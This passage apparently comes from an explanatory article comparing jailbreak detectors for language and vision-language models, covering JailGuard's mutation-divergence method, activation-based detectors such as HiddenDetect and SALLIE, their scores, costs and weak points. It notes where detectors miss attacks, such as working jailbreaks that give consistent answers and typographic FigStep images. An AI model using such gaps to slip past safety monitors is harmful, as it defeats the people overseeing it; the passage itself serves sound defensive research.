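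*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors against five kinds of attack on three models, LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. JailGuard, which compares finished answers, generally had lower average scores than detectors that read the model's internal activations, such as the one in *HiddenDetect* (2025). The advantage of those detectors was less reliable when each detector was judged on the attack it handled worst. Both papers introduce rival methods, so their tests may not favour JailGuard.

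A drop from 0.84 to below 0.6 is still large, and the selection of attacks may explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues used attacks that had worked on the model under test, while a standard benchmark usually includes many that fail. The model refuses those with or without a mutation, so its answers diverge little. JailGuard's all-refusal rule is meant to flag them, but a test that ranked inputs by divergence alone would place them among the ordinary requests. Separate scores for successful and failed attacks would show whether this happened. If JailGuard also did badly on the successful ones, that would be strong evidence that working jailbreaks can produce consistent answers on newer models.

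Running a model eight times per input also adds cost and delay, which Zhang and colleagues put at about one cent per prompt on GPT-3.5 and one to two seconds if the copies run in parallel. The detector in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) passes the input through the model only once, before the model writes anything, and compares the internal activations with those of about 65,000 labelled examples. On images given to Phi-3.5, including FigStep jailbreaks, it raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 0.99, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Unlike JailGuard, it needs access to the model's weights, and its threshold has to be set for each model. But it can detect a typographic jailbreak whose answers would stay the same under every mutation.
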